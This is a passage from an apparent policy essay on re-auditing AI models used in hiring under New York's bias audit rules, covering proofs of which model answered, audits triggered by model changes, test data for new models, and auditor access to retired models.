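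The provider produces all of these records, so they can't prove that it is honest. Chauvin and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could prove which model gave an answer. One of them, zkLLM, needs several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a chatbot. Another, TOPLOC, takes much less computation but still needs the provider's cooperation. For now, it would be more practical to let an inspector compare the provider's records with the system it is running, much as METR's staff have examined Anthropic's internal systems.

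### New audits after changes

Facchini argues that a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint should trigger a new audit, rather than audits depending only on a fixed date. Most of the expense is the auditor's time, because the computing cost is small. One run of Facchini's test takes 5,400 requests. If each contained 500 tokens and got 20 back, the run would cost less than $10 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used.

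The number of extra audits also seems manageable. At the rate that Chauvin and colleagues observed, a New York employer that ordered a new audit after every large suspected change would need a little under two audits a year instead of one. To limit the cost, it could rerun an automated test first and call in the auditor only if the results had changed.

New York's rules normally require a bias audit to use historical data from real applicants. On the day a supplier switches models, no such data exist for the new one. If the employer waits six months to collect them, hundreds of people may already have gone through an untested system. The city allows test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. An employer could therefore test a new model on invented applicants, like Facchini's founders, before using it, and check the results against real decisions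 later.

Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a group, since the bias persisted from one to the next. An employer that knew every recent model had favoured elite universities could prepare for the next one, for example by removing university names from CVs. But the employer could not have predicted from a group audit that DeepSeek's bias would move from the amount to the funding decision. Employers can use a group audit to decide what to test for, but they still have to test the model they are about to use.

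Repeating an audit to find out what changed also requires access to the old model. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this ends researchers' access for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which could suit a bank but probably not a university. A cheaper option would be for providers to give accredited auditors low-speed access to retired models for a year. Low speed would be enough because an audit of a few thousand requests can run overnight.
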